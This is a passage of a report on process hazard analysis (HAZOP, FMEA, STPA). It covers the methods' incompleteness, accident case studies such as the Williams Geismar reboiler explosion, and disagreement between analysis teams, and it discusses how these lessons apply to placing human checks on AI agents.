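The share of accidents that would have come as a surprise may be lower than 45 percent, because accidents often have several contributors and removing one may be enough to prevent the accident. If an accident has three contributors and a team has an independent 55 percent chance of finding each, it will find at least one of them 91 percent of the time and all three only 17 percent of the time. For three management failings at 33 percent each, the chance of finding at least one falls to 70 percent. The real chance of finding at least one is probably lower in both cases, because a team that misses one failing in maintenance may well miss the next for the same reason.

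The study dates from 1988 and had few predecessors. That same year, Suokas noted in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* that critics often called such analyses incomplete, although hardly anyone had evaluated them scientifically. Suokas's dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, also examined whether separate analysts of the same process agree.

### What investigators found missing

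The United States Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies. Its reports describe how real analyses failed, whereas the Finnish study relied on hypothetical judgments. The industry's general name for HAZOP, FMEA and similar studies is process hazard analysis. In *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, Kaszniak (2009) reviewed CSB investigations and concluded that continued misuse of these methods left hazards "undetected or unappreciated". In a journal version a year later, Kaszniak added that some companies had failed to apply the methods at all.

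MacGregor's *Results Matter* summarises a review of 21 major incidents between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common failing was that the hazard analysis team had not identified credible causes of an accident. MacGregor promotes a rival to HAZOP and so has a reason to stress this result, but the counts are Kaszniak's.

A later review, *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021), ranked the problems differently. In the 79 incidents it covered from the 2010s, the leading factors were design, preventive maintenance, and safeguards, and hazard analysis was not in the top three. Classification may explain part of the difference. If a vessel bursts because it has no relief valve, one investigator will call that a design fault, while another will blame the hazard analysis for missing it. Neither review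 can show how many plants had equally poor analyses and no accident.

Practitioners' lists are less systematic but more specific. *PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025), an article in *Chemical Engineering Progress*, describes ten common oversights. Miller and Lakhani are consultants writing from experience and give no frequencies. Some of their examples are hazards that a team identifies but describes too loosely. Many teams write only "potential overpressurization", although a vessel may only bulge at 1.3 times its maximum allowable pressure and will almost certainly burst at 3.5 times. In an AI pipeline, an entry such as "agent writes bad data" has the same defect, because the value of a check depends on how much harm the bad data would do.

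Miller and Lakhani also say that teams neglect operators' mistakes and dismiss severe scenarios as "double jeopardy" because two independent failures would have to coincide. They point out that catastrophes rarely result from a single failure. They advise teams to start with the severe outcome, assume it happens, and ask how anyone would detect it and limit the harm. A team that can't think why a compressor would vibrate badly can still recommend vibration sensors and gas detectors. This is good advice for placing human checks too, since a reviewer can catch a failure whose cause nobody has identified.

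### Start-up, shutdown and maintenance

HAZOP teams usually study a continuous plant in steady operation, where the design intent of each node stays the same. During a start-up, the intent changes from step to step. A valve that should be shut while operators fill a vessel with nitrogen may have to be open ten minutes later, so NO FLOW can be correct at one step and dangerous at the next. To analyze this kind of work, a team has to treat each step of the written procedure as a node and ask what would happen if somebody skipped it or did it incorrectly.

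In *Best Practices for Addressing Human Factors during PHAs/HAZOPs*, Bridges and Al-Zahrani (2019) estimate that about 70 percent of major accidents happen during non-routine operation, such as start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. They say the usual analysis of steady operation finds only 5 to 10 percent of the accident scenarios in those periods, and that perhaps more than 80 percent of plants and projects don't analyze those periods at all. These estimates come from the Process Improvement Institute, Bridges's consultancy, which carries out the kind of analysis it recommends.

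Insurers' figures are independent of the consultancy and somewhat lower. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) cites a 2016 analysis of large losses in the oil, gas and petrochemical industries. Operational failures, as opposed to failures such as corroded equipment, were the main cause of 57 percent of the losses, and more than 90 percent of those losses occurred during transitions or maintenance. Operational failures during transitions or maintenance were therefore the main cause of at least 51 percent of all the losses. A CSB digest on start-ups and shutdowns cites a 2010 study that attributed 50 percent of refinery incidents to start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. ExxonMobil led that study, according to Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'*.

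About half is therefore a safer estimate than 70 percent, although any such figure depends on which incidents the analysts include and how they define routine. Half is still far more than the share of time plants spend in non-routine operation. If a plant spent 5 percent of its time in non-routine operation and had half its accidents then, an accident would be 19 times as likely in a non-routine hour as in a routine one. At 70 percent, it would be 44 times as likely. Clarke agrees that HAZOPs at many sites concentrate on steady operation but gives no number, so the consultancy is the only source for the claim that 80 percent of plants skip the analysis.

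Clarke describes a 2004 accident at Formosa Plastics' plant in Illiopolis, Illinois. The plant had 24 reactors in groups of four with identical layouts. An operator cleaning one reactor apparently went to the matching position in another group, overrode a safety interlock, and opened a reactor that was in production. The escaping gas exploded and killed five people. Neither of the plant's two hazard analyses had covered cleaning.

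Even a team that recognizes non-routine work may not analyze it. Tew and Bridges (2017), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, quote the CSB's findings on the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, where a heat exchanger burst in 2010 and killed seven workers. A team that reviewed the unit in 2006 identified start-up as a non-routine operation and noted that existing procedures dealt with it, but nobody examined whether those procedures protected workers against mistakes. The CSB found that the immediate cause was hydrogen damage that had weakened the steel over many years. A study of the start-up steps might not have revealed this damage, but it could have led the company to keep more people away from equipment that often leaked during start-up.

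The corresponding work in AI includes retraining a model, rolling it back to an earlier version and making urgent fixes. A team that studies only the normal path from data to release will probably leave these out, as most HAZOP teams apparently leave out start-up.

### The Williams explosion

Finding a hazard does not remove it. On 13 June 2013 a vessel exploded at the Williams company's plant in Geismar, Louisiana. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries. The CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) sets out twelve years of records, which show that one team missed a hazard, the next team found it, and the company never removed it.

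The vessel was one of two reboilers that supplied heat to a column for separating propylene from propane. Hot water ran through tubes inside each reboiler and boiled the liquid propane around them. In the original design both reboilers ran continuously, and relief valves on top of the column protected both from excess pressure. The water gradually clogged the tubes, so in 2001 Williams installed valves that let workers clean one reboiler while the other ran. But shutting the new valves on an idle reboiler also cut it off from the relief valves. If it contained liquid propane and somebody let hot water into the tubes, the propane would expand until the steel burst.

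Williams had a procedure for reviewing such changes in advance, but its staff completed the review after the plant was running again. They marked on a checklist that the change did not need a hazard analysis. Nobody answered the question on a separate safety form about whether a hazard analysis had been completed, and management approved the form anyway.

A team analyzed this part of the plant in 2001. It considered what would happen if the new valves were closed when they should be open, but foresaw only a minor upset. In 2006 another team recognized that the reboilers could burst, and recommended locking open at least one valve on each. The contractor who led the team wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time. Workers locked open a valve on only the reboiler in use, and in January 2010 the company's tracking system listed the recommendation as complete.

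Williams had further chances to notice the mistake. In 2008 an outside engineer identified the same hazard and emailed the company, which relied on the recommendation it already had. In 2011 a third team consulted the tracking system but did not go to look at the valves. It recorded locked valves on both reboilers as safeguards and rated the accident "improbable". In 2012 a records coordinator pointed out that, according to the list of locks, only the reboiler in use should have one. The coordinator added a note to the drawing, and management closed the matter.

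By June 2013 the second reboiler had been idle for 16 months. Propane had collected inside, perhaps through a leaking valve, and the vessel had no instrument to detect it. When the flow of hot water through the other reboiler fell, a supervisor went to investigate. The supervisor tried to consult the operations manager about switching reboilers, but the manager was unavailable. The CSB concluded that the supervisor probably then opened the hot-water valves on the idle reboiler, though it could not establish why. The idle reboiler exploded about three minutes later. Clogging was a familiar problem, but Williams had not analyzed the hazards of troubleshooting it or written a procedure for doing so.

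A better HAZOP in 2001 might have prevented the explosion, but after 2006 the company knew about the hazard and needed a check on its own repairs. The CSB recommends that somebody inspect the equipment before a company closes a recommendation. A worker could have walked to the idle reboiler and seen that neither valve had a lock. The 2011 team could have been a second check, but it relied on the same faulty record, which is complete dependence in Swain and Guttmann's terms. Similarly, if an AI developer accepts a recommendation to have specialists reread labels, someone should look at the reread labels rather than at a ticket marked "done".

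The recommended safeguard also depended on people using it correctly. The CSB cites industry guidance that assumes a relief valve fails one time in 100 and a lock of this kind one time in ten. A relief valve on each reboiler would also have been harder to install wrongly, because it would not have mattered that the team was confused about which reboiler was running. Williams fitted relief valves after the accident.

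Other companies have failed to act on hazards they knew about. At the Formosa plant, a 1992 analysis recommended that nobody override the interlock without direct supervision. According to Clarke, the team that reviewed it in 1999 accepted the existing controls. At the Motiva refinery in Delaware, inspectors asked in three successive annual reports for full internal inspections of leaking acid tanks. Three weeks before an explosion killed a worker there in 2001, an operator formally reported holes in two of the tanks. The CSB found that Motiva investigated the report but did not correct the problems.

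In 2005, an explosion during a restart killed 15 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City. Supervisors knew that a level sensor was faulty but signed off equipment checks as if workers had done them. The checks were scheduled at a sensible point, before the restart, but failed because nobody did them.

### Do the analyses prevent accidents?

Despite these failures, a good deal of evidence supports the methods. Chemical companies used them voluntarily for decades before American law required them. The 2006 team at Williams found a lethal hazard that the people who installed the valves had missed, and in Crawley's case of the Clyde platform, a company acted on such a finding. Accident investigators rarely see cases like Clyde because fixing a hazard in time prevents the accident they would have investigated.

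The main American requirement is the Process Safety Management standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992 for processes involving highly hazardous chemicals. Employers must "identify, evaluate, and control" process hazards, consider human factors, and update the analysis at least every five years. They may choose HAZOP, FMEA or another suitable method. Miller and Lakhani say that HAZOP use grew exponentially after the standard appeared. The Environmental Protection Agency has a similar rule.

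The standard covers hazards in every mode of operation, and an appendix mentions non-routine work. Tew and Bridges nevertheless report that many companies defend leaving out non-routine procedures by saying that OSHA never told them to analyze these. Companies may also decline a recommendation, but under OSHA's enforcement guidance they should show in writing that the analysis contained a material error, that the measure is infeasible or unnecessary for workers' safety, or that another measure would protect workers well enough. Miller and Lakhani say companies often decline without giving any of these reasons.

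It is hard to tell whether hazard analysis has lowered the accident rate. The 1992 standard introduced it together with requirements for training, written procedures, maintenance and the review of changes, so any of these could explain a later fall in accidents. Because every covered plant has to comply, there is no comparable group without analyses. Comparing careful plants with less careful ones doesn't isolate the effect either, because plants that analyze hazards carefully are probably also better at maintenance. The data are also poor. Wang and colleagues found that existing databases differ in scope, that companies report incidents inconsistently, and that no database contains everything needed to study the serious incidents of one industry in one country.

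Major accidents are also rare. Suppose an ordinary plant has one every 1,000 years and better analysis would halve that rate. Researchers who followed 100 ordinary plants and 100 plants with better analysis for ten years would expect one accident in the first group and half an accident in the second. They would need tens of thousands of plant-years of data to detect the difference reliably.

The closest to a direct test is *Four major gaps in PSM worldwide* (2019), from Bridges's consultancy. It compares companies and sites that keep having major accidents with those that don't, and finds that the accident-prone ones share four gaps. They lack hazard analyses of all modes of operation, clear work instructions, thorough reporting and investigation of near misses, and adequate attention to human factors. The comparison is the right kind because it includes sites without major accidents. But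 a site with all four gaps is probably badly run in other ways, so the comparison can't show how many accidents better hazard analysis alone would prevent.

Tew and Bridges go further and claim that analyzing non-routine operation returns nearly 1,000 times its cost, mainly by preventing catastrophes. If such an analysis cost $100,000 and a catastrophe cost $1 billion (both figures are invented), the analysis would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe by about ten percentage points for the claim to hold. That may be plausible for a plant as exposed as Williams was in 2006, but the accident records do not establish it for plants in general.

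Companies that run AI agents could measure the effect of hazard analysis far more easily than chemical plants can, at least for common failures. A company with 500 tasks a day could add the check that the analysis recommends to a random half of them and compare the two halves' losses after a month. It would have as much trouble as the plants in measuring the effect on failures as rare as chemical explosions.

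## What happens when different teams analyse the same process

A company that uses hazard analysis to decide where to put a human check usually relies on one worksheet written by one team. If another team would have listed different failures, the location of the check depends partly on who was on the team. Researchers can test for this by giving the same process to two teams and comparing their worksheets, without waiting years for accidents.

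*On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas's 1985 dissertation, compared parallel, independent studies of the same object using HAZOP and work safety analysis, which examines a job task by task. Suokas concluded that the search in both methods is closer to a heuristic than to an algorithm. The first step in a HAZOP is algorithmic, since any team that combines the guide word NO with "flow" gets NO FLOW. But there is no procedure for working out what could cause NO FLOW, so the team relies on memory and imagination. Someone who once found a valve left shut after maintenance will think of shut valves. Suokas still judged that the analyses produced a large amount of valuable information for preventing accidents.

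### Chemical plants analyzed more than once

Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, compared HAZOPs of two processes, each run at several sites. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in every site's. Schmidt and Herbig, who are safety consultants, attribute this to differences in method and in judgments of likelihood and consequences. Even after allowing for these differences, they found that teams made different recommendations. They think a HAZOP is valuable because it imposes discipline on a team and records the team's judgments, which they regard as subjective.

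To gauge how poor this agreement is, suppose each of three sites has the same independent chance of recognizing any given hazard. If hazards recognized by only one site are as common as hazards recognized by all three, that chance is about 63 percent. All three sites would then miss about 5 percent of the hazards, and more if some hazards are harder to see than others.

The Process Improvement Institute, Bridges's consultancy, reports a much better result. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams each carry out a HAZOP of the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80 percent, and each team missed 5 percent of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If three independent teams each found 80 percent of hazards, about five times as many hazards would be found by all three as by only one, so the number of sites alone cannot explain the gap between the two results.

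Different conditions probably explain some of the difference. The consultancy says its figures apply when a study has an experienced leader, experts from the unit, up-to-date drawings and a separate analysis of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. Schmidt and Herbig's sites used whatever teams and drawings were available. Schmidt and Herbig also concede that "identical" plants rarely are identical, so the plants may have differed physically, in which case a team that left out a hazard was sometimes right to do so. However, the consultancy sells HAZOPs, and it gives neither the number of scenarios nor a rule for deciding when two count as the same.

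*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on a European project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. The teams had the same documents, a joint site visit and a set of common assumptions. Their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events. Whether the teams appear to agree therefore depends on how closely their worksheets are compared. The detail matters when deciding where to place a human check, because "Ammonia escapes during unloading" could call for inspecting the hose beforehand or for having somebody watch the driver, depending on the cause.

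Six of the seven teams also estimated how often the same set of accidents would happen. They agreed most closely on a broken four-inch pipe, where the highest estimate was about 12 times the lowest. For a break between an ammonia truck and its unloading arm, the highest was about 25,000 times the lowest. Many of the differences came from assumptions that aren't visible in the final number. For a leak from the main feed pipe, one team counted 10 metres of pipe, while four others counted between 850 and 1,000 metres. The team that counted 10 metres still estimated the highest frequency, because it added damage from outside, such as a collision.

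Lauridsen and colleagues found that these six teams agreed well on how to rank the accidents, especially the most and least likely ones. This is reassuring, because a company choosing between two places for a check needs to know the relative size of the losses more than their absolute size. The teams agreed less about the middle of the list. One team ranked the truck accident second most likely, while another put it in the bottom half.

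### Estimating what both teams missed

Analysts can also use the two teams' worksheets to estimate how many hazards neither team found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then checks what share of a second catch is marked. If 80 percent of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about 80 percent of the fish in the pond.

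Suppose two teams find 50 scenarios each and share 40 of them. The second team has found 40 of the first team's 50, or 80 percent. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its own 50 scenarios are 80 percent of the total:

estimated total = (50 × 50) / 40 = 62.5

Together the teams found 60 different scenarios (50 + 50 − 40), so an estimated two or three were missed by both. A standard correction for small samples gives nearly the same estimated total, 62.4.

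Software engineers use the same calculation to decide whether to keep inspecting a document for defects. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), a suitable estimate needs at least four inspectors, but a hazard study could usually have only two teams. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions are missing from logs.

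The formula's weak point is its assumption that the teams find hazards independently and are equally likely to find each one. Suppose a process has 100 hazards. Fifty are visible on the drawings, and each team finds 90 percent of them. The other 50 arise from what the night shift does in practice, and each team finds only 10 percent of them. On average, each team lists 50 hazards, and 41 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 61 instead of 100. The estimate is too low because both teams are good at finding the same hazards, so their lists overlap heavily even though both are far from complete.

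The estimate is therefore a lower bound when teams share blind spots, and hazard analysts are likely to share them because they have similar training, read the same drawings and use the same guide words. Miller and Lakhani's list of ten common oversights is evidence that different teams miss some of the same things. In the example with 62.5 scenarios, at least two or three are probably missing.

Even the lower bound depends on matching the scenarios correctly. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on a computer-checked proof, works out what happens if one list is complete and the other contains false entries. For the two teams here, suppose the first team's 50 scenarios were the complete set and ten of the second team's entries were mistakes. The formula would still give 62.5, although the true total is 50. It would also give 62.5 if the ten entries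 were real hazards that the first team had listed in other words and nobody noticed. The estimate can also be too high when the teams have very different expertise, because their lists may overlap little even if together they have found nearly everything.

### Two hospital teams and two antibiotics

The most detailed comparison is of the two hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) describes how far the teams agreed. Both worked for the same National Health Service trust in England, and each carried out an FMEA of the use of vancomycin and gentamicin. Staff give these antibiotics into a vein and measure the level in the patient's blood, since too much can damage the kidneys or hearing. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times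 for 90 minutes. The same leader and facilitator guided both teams through the steps without joining the discussion.

The teams described the process in much the same way, from prescribing through administering to monitoring. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, making 83 different failures in all. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of about 147, which would mean that the two teams together missed more than 60. The estimate is rough because the teams wrote at different levels of detail, and Shebl sometimes had to match one failure on the first list with several on the second.

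The scores differed even more than the lists.

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Range of RPNs | 12 to 168 | 32 to 576 |
| Sum of all 50 RPNs | 3,589 | 11,585 |
| Sum for the 17 shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |
| Failures with an RPN of 168 or more | 3 | 34 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 |

The two teams differed in how they ranked the failures as well as in how high they scored them, and their top fives had no failure in common. The first team's top five were prescribing and monitoring failures, such as not checking kidney function and doctors not seeing the blood results. The second team's top three were all failures in giving the drug: at the wrong time, at the wrong rate, or late because staff were waiting for blood results. A hospital with one pharmacist to spare for checking would have put the pharmacist beside the prescribing doctor if it followed the first team's ranking,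 and at the bedside if it followed the second's.

The teams' membership explains part of this disagreement. The first team included a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the second had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews. Shebl had planned to have each team score its failures again later, but the members could not spare the time, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement would have appeared if the same team had scored twice.

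To check the teams' work, Shebl and colleagues then had a researcher follow pharmacists on the wards for two weeks. The researcher found the same main steps that the teams had mapped. They next showed the results to 56 health professionals who had not taken part. Only three replied, all senior doctors, and one of them pointed out that the teams had overlooked checks for allergies and the recording of the patient's weight and age.

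The strongest test used the three years of incident reports, which contained 22 relevant incidents with the two drugs. Thirteen, or 59 percent, were of a type that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. Neither team had listed omitted doses, which were the most commonly reported failure.

The 59 percent is close to the 55 percent of accident contributors that Suokas and Pyy's assessors expected the methods to find, but this is partly coincidence, because with only 22 incidents the true share could be anywhere from about 39 to 77 percent. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which a reporting system caught only about 6 percent of the harmful events found by a review of patients' records.

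Both lists included giving a dose at the wrong time but not omitting it altogether. The two failures need different remedies, even though a lenient judge might have counted an omitted dose as an extreme case of wrong timing. A nurse about to give a drug can check the clock, but nobody is at the bedside to check a dose that everyone has forgotten. Similarly, one team listed giving a drug by the wrong route but not prescribing it by the wrong route, which happens at an earlier step and involves a different person.

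A HAZOP team would probably have considered omitted doses within minutes, because NO is usually the first guide word, and applying it to "give the dose" produces "no dose". The FMEA teams had no such prompt and relied on brainstorming. This supports using guide words on human procedures, although one missed failure doesn't show that HAZOP is better in general.

### Agreement over scores

A study of breast radiotherapy seems to contradict the hospital result. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface-guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, Bright, Foster and colleagues (2022) examined a treatment in which cameras track the skin of a patient holding a deep breath. A first group of six staff mapped the process, listed 57 failure modes with 165 combinations of cause and effect, and scored each combination. A second group of five, trained for only half an hour, rescored them. The two groups'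 average RPNs differed significantly for only 5 percent of the combinations.

However, the second group worked from the first group's list instead of looking for failures itself, so the study tests the scoring but not the search for failures, where the antibiotic teams diverged most. The 5 percent is also weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. Bright and colleagues called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5 percent of the time, so about 5 percent of comparisons would come out as significant even if the two groups scored alike. But with six scorers against five, only a large difference would register, and the test could easily have missed smaller ones.

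The second group's scores were higher on average, with a mean RPN of 95 compared with 68 in the first group. The first group had considered acting on every combination above 92, but found that this gave 33 combinations, too many to handle. The second group's median was 96, so the same cut-off would have selected more than half of its list. Two groups can therefore pass a test of agreement on nearly every line and still disagree about how much work is needed.

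Profession made more difference than group. Physicists and radiotherapists differed significantly on 12 percent of the RPNs and on 44 percent of the detectability scores, with physicists generally rating failures as harder to detect. The differences were largest at steps that the therapists carried out, alone or with physicists. Bright and colleagues suspect that the physicists, who had designed many of the department's checks, knew better what each check could catch. Or people may trust their own vigilance more than their colleagues do. In either case, a detectability score partly depends on who gave it, so an analyst who uses it to predict how well a human check will work should find out who that was.

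### HAZOP against a rival method

In *Results Matter*, MacGregor compared real HAZOPs from three oil and gas cases with a method called process flow failure modes (PFFM). A PFFM analyst follows the flow through the drawings, imagines each component failing and each operator making a mistake, and lists the causes before the team meets. The HAZOPs listed 822 causes, 49 percent as many as the 1,682 listed using PFFM.

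Only the third case, a refinery unit that turns heavy oil into lighter products and coke, had a complete PFFM review with a team. In the other two, the PFFM figures came from lists prepared from drawings. In the third case, 1,024 causes appeared only in the PFFM review and 95 only in the HAZOP. The HAZOP team had not considered fires and had assumed that valves stood where the drawings showed them, the same trust in records that proved fatal at Williams. But twice as many causes led to only about a third more recommendations. (The company had already carried out some of the HAZOP's recommendations by then, which may have narrowed the gap.)

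MacGregor runs an engineering firm and has promoted PFFM in print since 2004, and the comparison favours it in several ways. Counting causes favours a method in which the team asks six fixed questions about every incoming stream, whether or not the answers matter. The two reviews of the refinery unit also had different teams, sharing only one operator. The antibiotic study suggests that two teams would produce very different lists even with the same method, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the team.

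The causes that only HAZOP found are useful evidence because they run against MacGregor's interest. In the two smaller cases, they included the location of equipment, maintenance problems and the danger of hail and forest fires. Only people who worked at the site would know about most of these. A company that generated its worksheet entirely from documents, as it might be tempted to do for a software pipeline, would risk missing causes like these.

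### Choosing a check from more than one worksheet

A missing failure can change the best place for a check as well as its value. In the refund example, approval before the database write averted $29,000 of losses and review afterwards averted $9,250. Suppose a second team adds a failure that the first overlooked: the agent closes some requests without issuing the refund, the software equivalent of an omitted dose. It happens in 200 of the 10,000 tasks and costs $200 each time in complaints and lost customers. Approval before the write catches none of these cases, because there is no write to approve. If later reviewers start from the customers' requests and catch 60 percent in time, their check averts another $24,000. Its total rises to $33,250, and it becomes the better place. (These figures are invented too.)

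The company should therefore calculate the value of each place twice, once from each team's worksheet. If the same place has the highest value both times, the teams' disagreements do not matter for this decision. If not, the company can look for the few failures that cause the difference and collect data on those, which is much less work than reconciling 83 failures.

A second team is not very expensive. Seven people in four 90-minute meetings spend 42 hours, which costs $1,680 at $40 an hour, about half of what the refund company would pay for one check on 10,000 tasks. Finding the people is harder. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight FMEAs in a Finnish children's hospital, each carried out by a single team of three to six people. Staff had proposed 19 topics and dropped seven because nobody had time. A company with several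 similar plants or pipelines can get a second opinion more cheaply by comparing the worksheets it already has. *The Benefits of Comparing Similar Hazards across 'Sister' Plants* (Downes, 2008) recommends this, based on experience at the chemical company FMC.

Checking incident data takes even less effort, and it can reveal failures that both teams overlooked. The antibiotic teams could have read all 22 reports in an afternoon and would have found seven omitted doses. Shebl and colleagues recommend that FMEA teams use such reports and audits alongside their own experience. But a new process has no reports. The radiotherapy department was the first in its hospital system to use its technique, and had little information beyond the one error that had prompted the analysis.

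Templates make every team consider the same scenarios. *An Overview of PHA Templates and Checklists Developed for a Refining System* (2023) describes how Chevron spent several years developing them with about 70 experts. Its refineries had ranked similar accidents orders of magnitude apart, and teams had missed known hazards such as backflow even when the company's databases contained incidents. The experts disagreed as well, so more experienced teams did not solve the problem. Chevron therefore had teams use computer models instead of their own judgment to rate the severity of most leaks. *Benchmark risk analysis models*, a Dutch comparison of calculation tools, also found that results differed. Most were within a factor of ten of each other, and they differed most where official guidance was least established.

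Chevron's staff worried that teams with templates would stop thinking for themselves. The teams reported that the benefits outweighed this, and they began to consult experts more about unusual designs, since the templates already covered the ordinary ones. But Chevron has not published counts of the hazards found before and after it introduced templates, and closer agreement between teams would not show that they miss fewer hazards. If a template leaves out a hazard, every team that relies on it will probably leave out the same one. Their worksheets will match, and the capture-recapture estimate of missed hazards will be zero. A company that adopts templates should therefore have at least one team analyze the process without them first.

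## Why software and adaptive systems are harder to analyse

The teams that studied the ammonia store and the two antibiotics disagreed about what could go wrong, but what they studied stayed the same. The store had drawings, its pipes and valves were separate objects, and it would look much the same a year later. Software is harder to analyse in all these respects, a trained model is harder still, and an agent that chooses its own steps is the hardest of the three.

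### What HAZOP and FMEA take for granted

A HAZOP team starts from the design intent. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) points out that HAZOP assumes problems arise only through deviations from that intent. This is reasonable if the team knows the intent and the intent is right. Ordinary software usually has a written specification, but if the specification is wrong, a program can cause harm while following it exactly. The developers of a model that sorts posts can say that it should recognize threats, but they can't write down the right answer for every possible post, and people will disagree about some of them. An agent gets much of its design intent from a user's instruction moments before it acts, and an instruction such as "Clean up the customer database" doesn't specify which records the user wants to keep.

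Both methods also require analysts to divide a system into parts and examine them one at a time. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) calls this the traditional approach to complexity. According to the *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides on the theory behind STPA, this approach works only if the parts operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do together.

A part can behave differently in a new system, as the Ariane 5 rocket shows. Holthaus explains in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that one of the rocket's programs handled a number as a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The program had worked on Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5's first flight it produced an error. Other software treated the result as the rocket's true orientation, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

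A trained model is hard to divide into parts. The same weights contribute to many different answers, so retraining the model to catch more threats can change how it handles spam. An agent's tool calls are also hard to analyse separately, though they look easier to separate, because the harm one call does can depend on whether an earlier one worked. For example, a failed backup turns deleting the original file from a harmless step into a disastrous one.

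An FMEA team has to list the ways each part can fail. A pump can stop, leak or run backwards, and an engineer can write down most of these in a few minutes. Software fails under particular combinations of conditions rather than from wear, and a program with only 20 yes-or-no conditions has more than a million combinations. An agent with ten tools can make forty calls in 10⁴⁰ different sequences, not counting differences in what it writes in each call.

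Finally, an analysis stays useful only while the system resembles the one the team studied. A company may update its software every week and retrain its model every few months. An agent has no fixed sequence of nodes even on the day of the analysis. (The list of tools that the agent may use is more stable, so an analyst could treat each tool as a node instead.)

These problems are worse for some AI systems than for others. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied hazard analysis to three AI systems and found that the difficulty depended on how opaque and autonomous the system was and how complex its outputs were. A linear formula that predicts infections is much easier to analyze than a model that generates images.

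### Adapting the methods to computers

Engineers have been adapting HAZOP to computers for more than thirty years. Qi and colleagues mention CHAZOP, a 1991 version for computer-based systems, and PES-HAZOP, a 1993 version for programmable electronic systems. These adaptations apply guide words to information instead of to liquids and gases. For example, applying the guide word NO to "temperature reading" gives a missing reading.

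Qi and colleagues consider both versions obsolete for systems that contain trained models. They think HAZOP has succeeded on relatively simple systems but often does poorly on complex ones. Their own version has separate levels for the whole system, the model's development and the model's internal workings. It also redefines some guide words, so LESS, which once meant too little water, now means too little data. This makes HAZOP easier to apply, but the team still has to know the right amount of data.

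Software FMEA is a similar adaptation. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) explains that analysts using it count incorrect behaviour as a failure, because software components often do not fail the way hardware does. The paper cites earlier work that found the method best suited to a high-level analysis early in the design. It also describes an experiment by Stålhane and Sindre in which FMEA was better for finding failures in a system's inner workings, while a method that starts from descriptions of how people use or misuse the system was better for finding failures in users' interactions with it.

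Software FMEA also has the defects of the risk priority number (RPN). Sulaman and colleagues scored failures in a car's collision-avoidance system on three five-point scales, so the RPN could range from 1 to 125. An attack that impersonates one of the car's sensors received the highest severity score but an RPN of only 15, because the analyst thought it very unlikely. Sulaman and colleagues call this RPN misleading and say the system must block such attacks.

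### An accident in which the software followed its rules

Airliners use thrust reversers to slow down after landing. Reversing an engine in the air could be catastrophic, so software on the Airbus A320 blocked the reversers until it had evidence that the plane was on the ground. In 1993 this precaution contributed to a crash at Warsaw. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) lists the evidence the software used, including a weight of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots.

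The plane landed in unusual conditions, and the reversers did not deploy. The pilots could not deploy them by hand because the software also blocked manual control. It released the reversers nine seconds after touchdown. At 150 knots, a plane covers almost 700 metres in that time. The plane ran off the end of the runway, crashed and caught fire.

An FMEA analyst could have checked the sensors, the wheels and the software without finding the problem, because each worked as designed. A HAZOP team might have found it by combining NO with "reverse thrust", if somebody had asked whether a plane could be on the ground without meeting the software's conditions. The pilots knew that they had landed, so in the Dagstuhl seminar's terms they had epistemic access, but they had no causal power.

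### The four steps of STPA

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s to deal with accidents like this one. She treats safety as a problem of control, so analysts using STPA look for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment* (Yamaguchi and Thomas, 2019) sets out STPA's four steps. We can illustrate them with an invented example in which a release manager decides whether a new version of the post-sorting model goes into use.

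The analyst starts by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is that somebody comes to harm after the company leaves a threat online. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. One example is using a model that misses threats. A system can remain in a hazardous state for weeks before anyone suffers, which gives people time to notice the hazard.

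Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The release manager can approve a version of the model, refuse it, or return to an earlier one, and gets feedback from evaluation reports and users' complaints. The diagram also shows what the manager believes about the model and which executives set the manager's deadlines.

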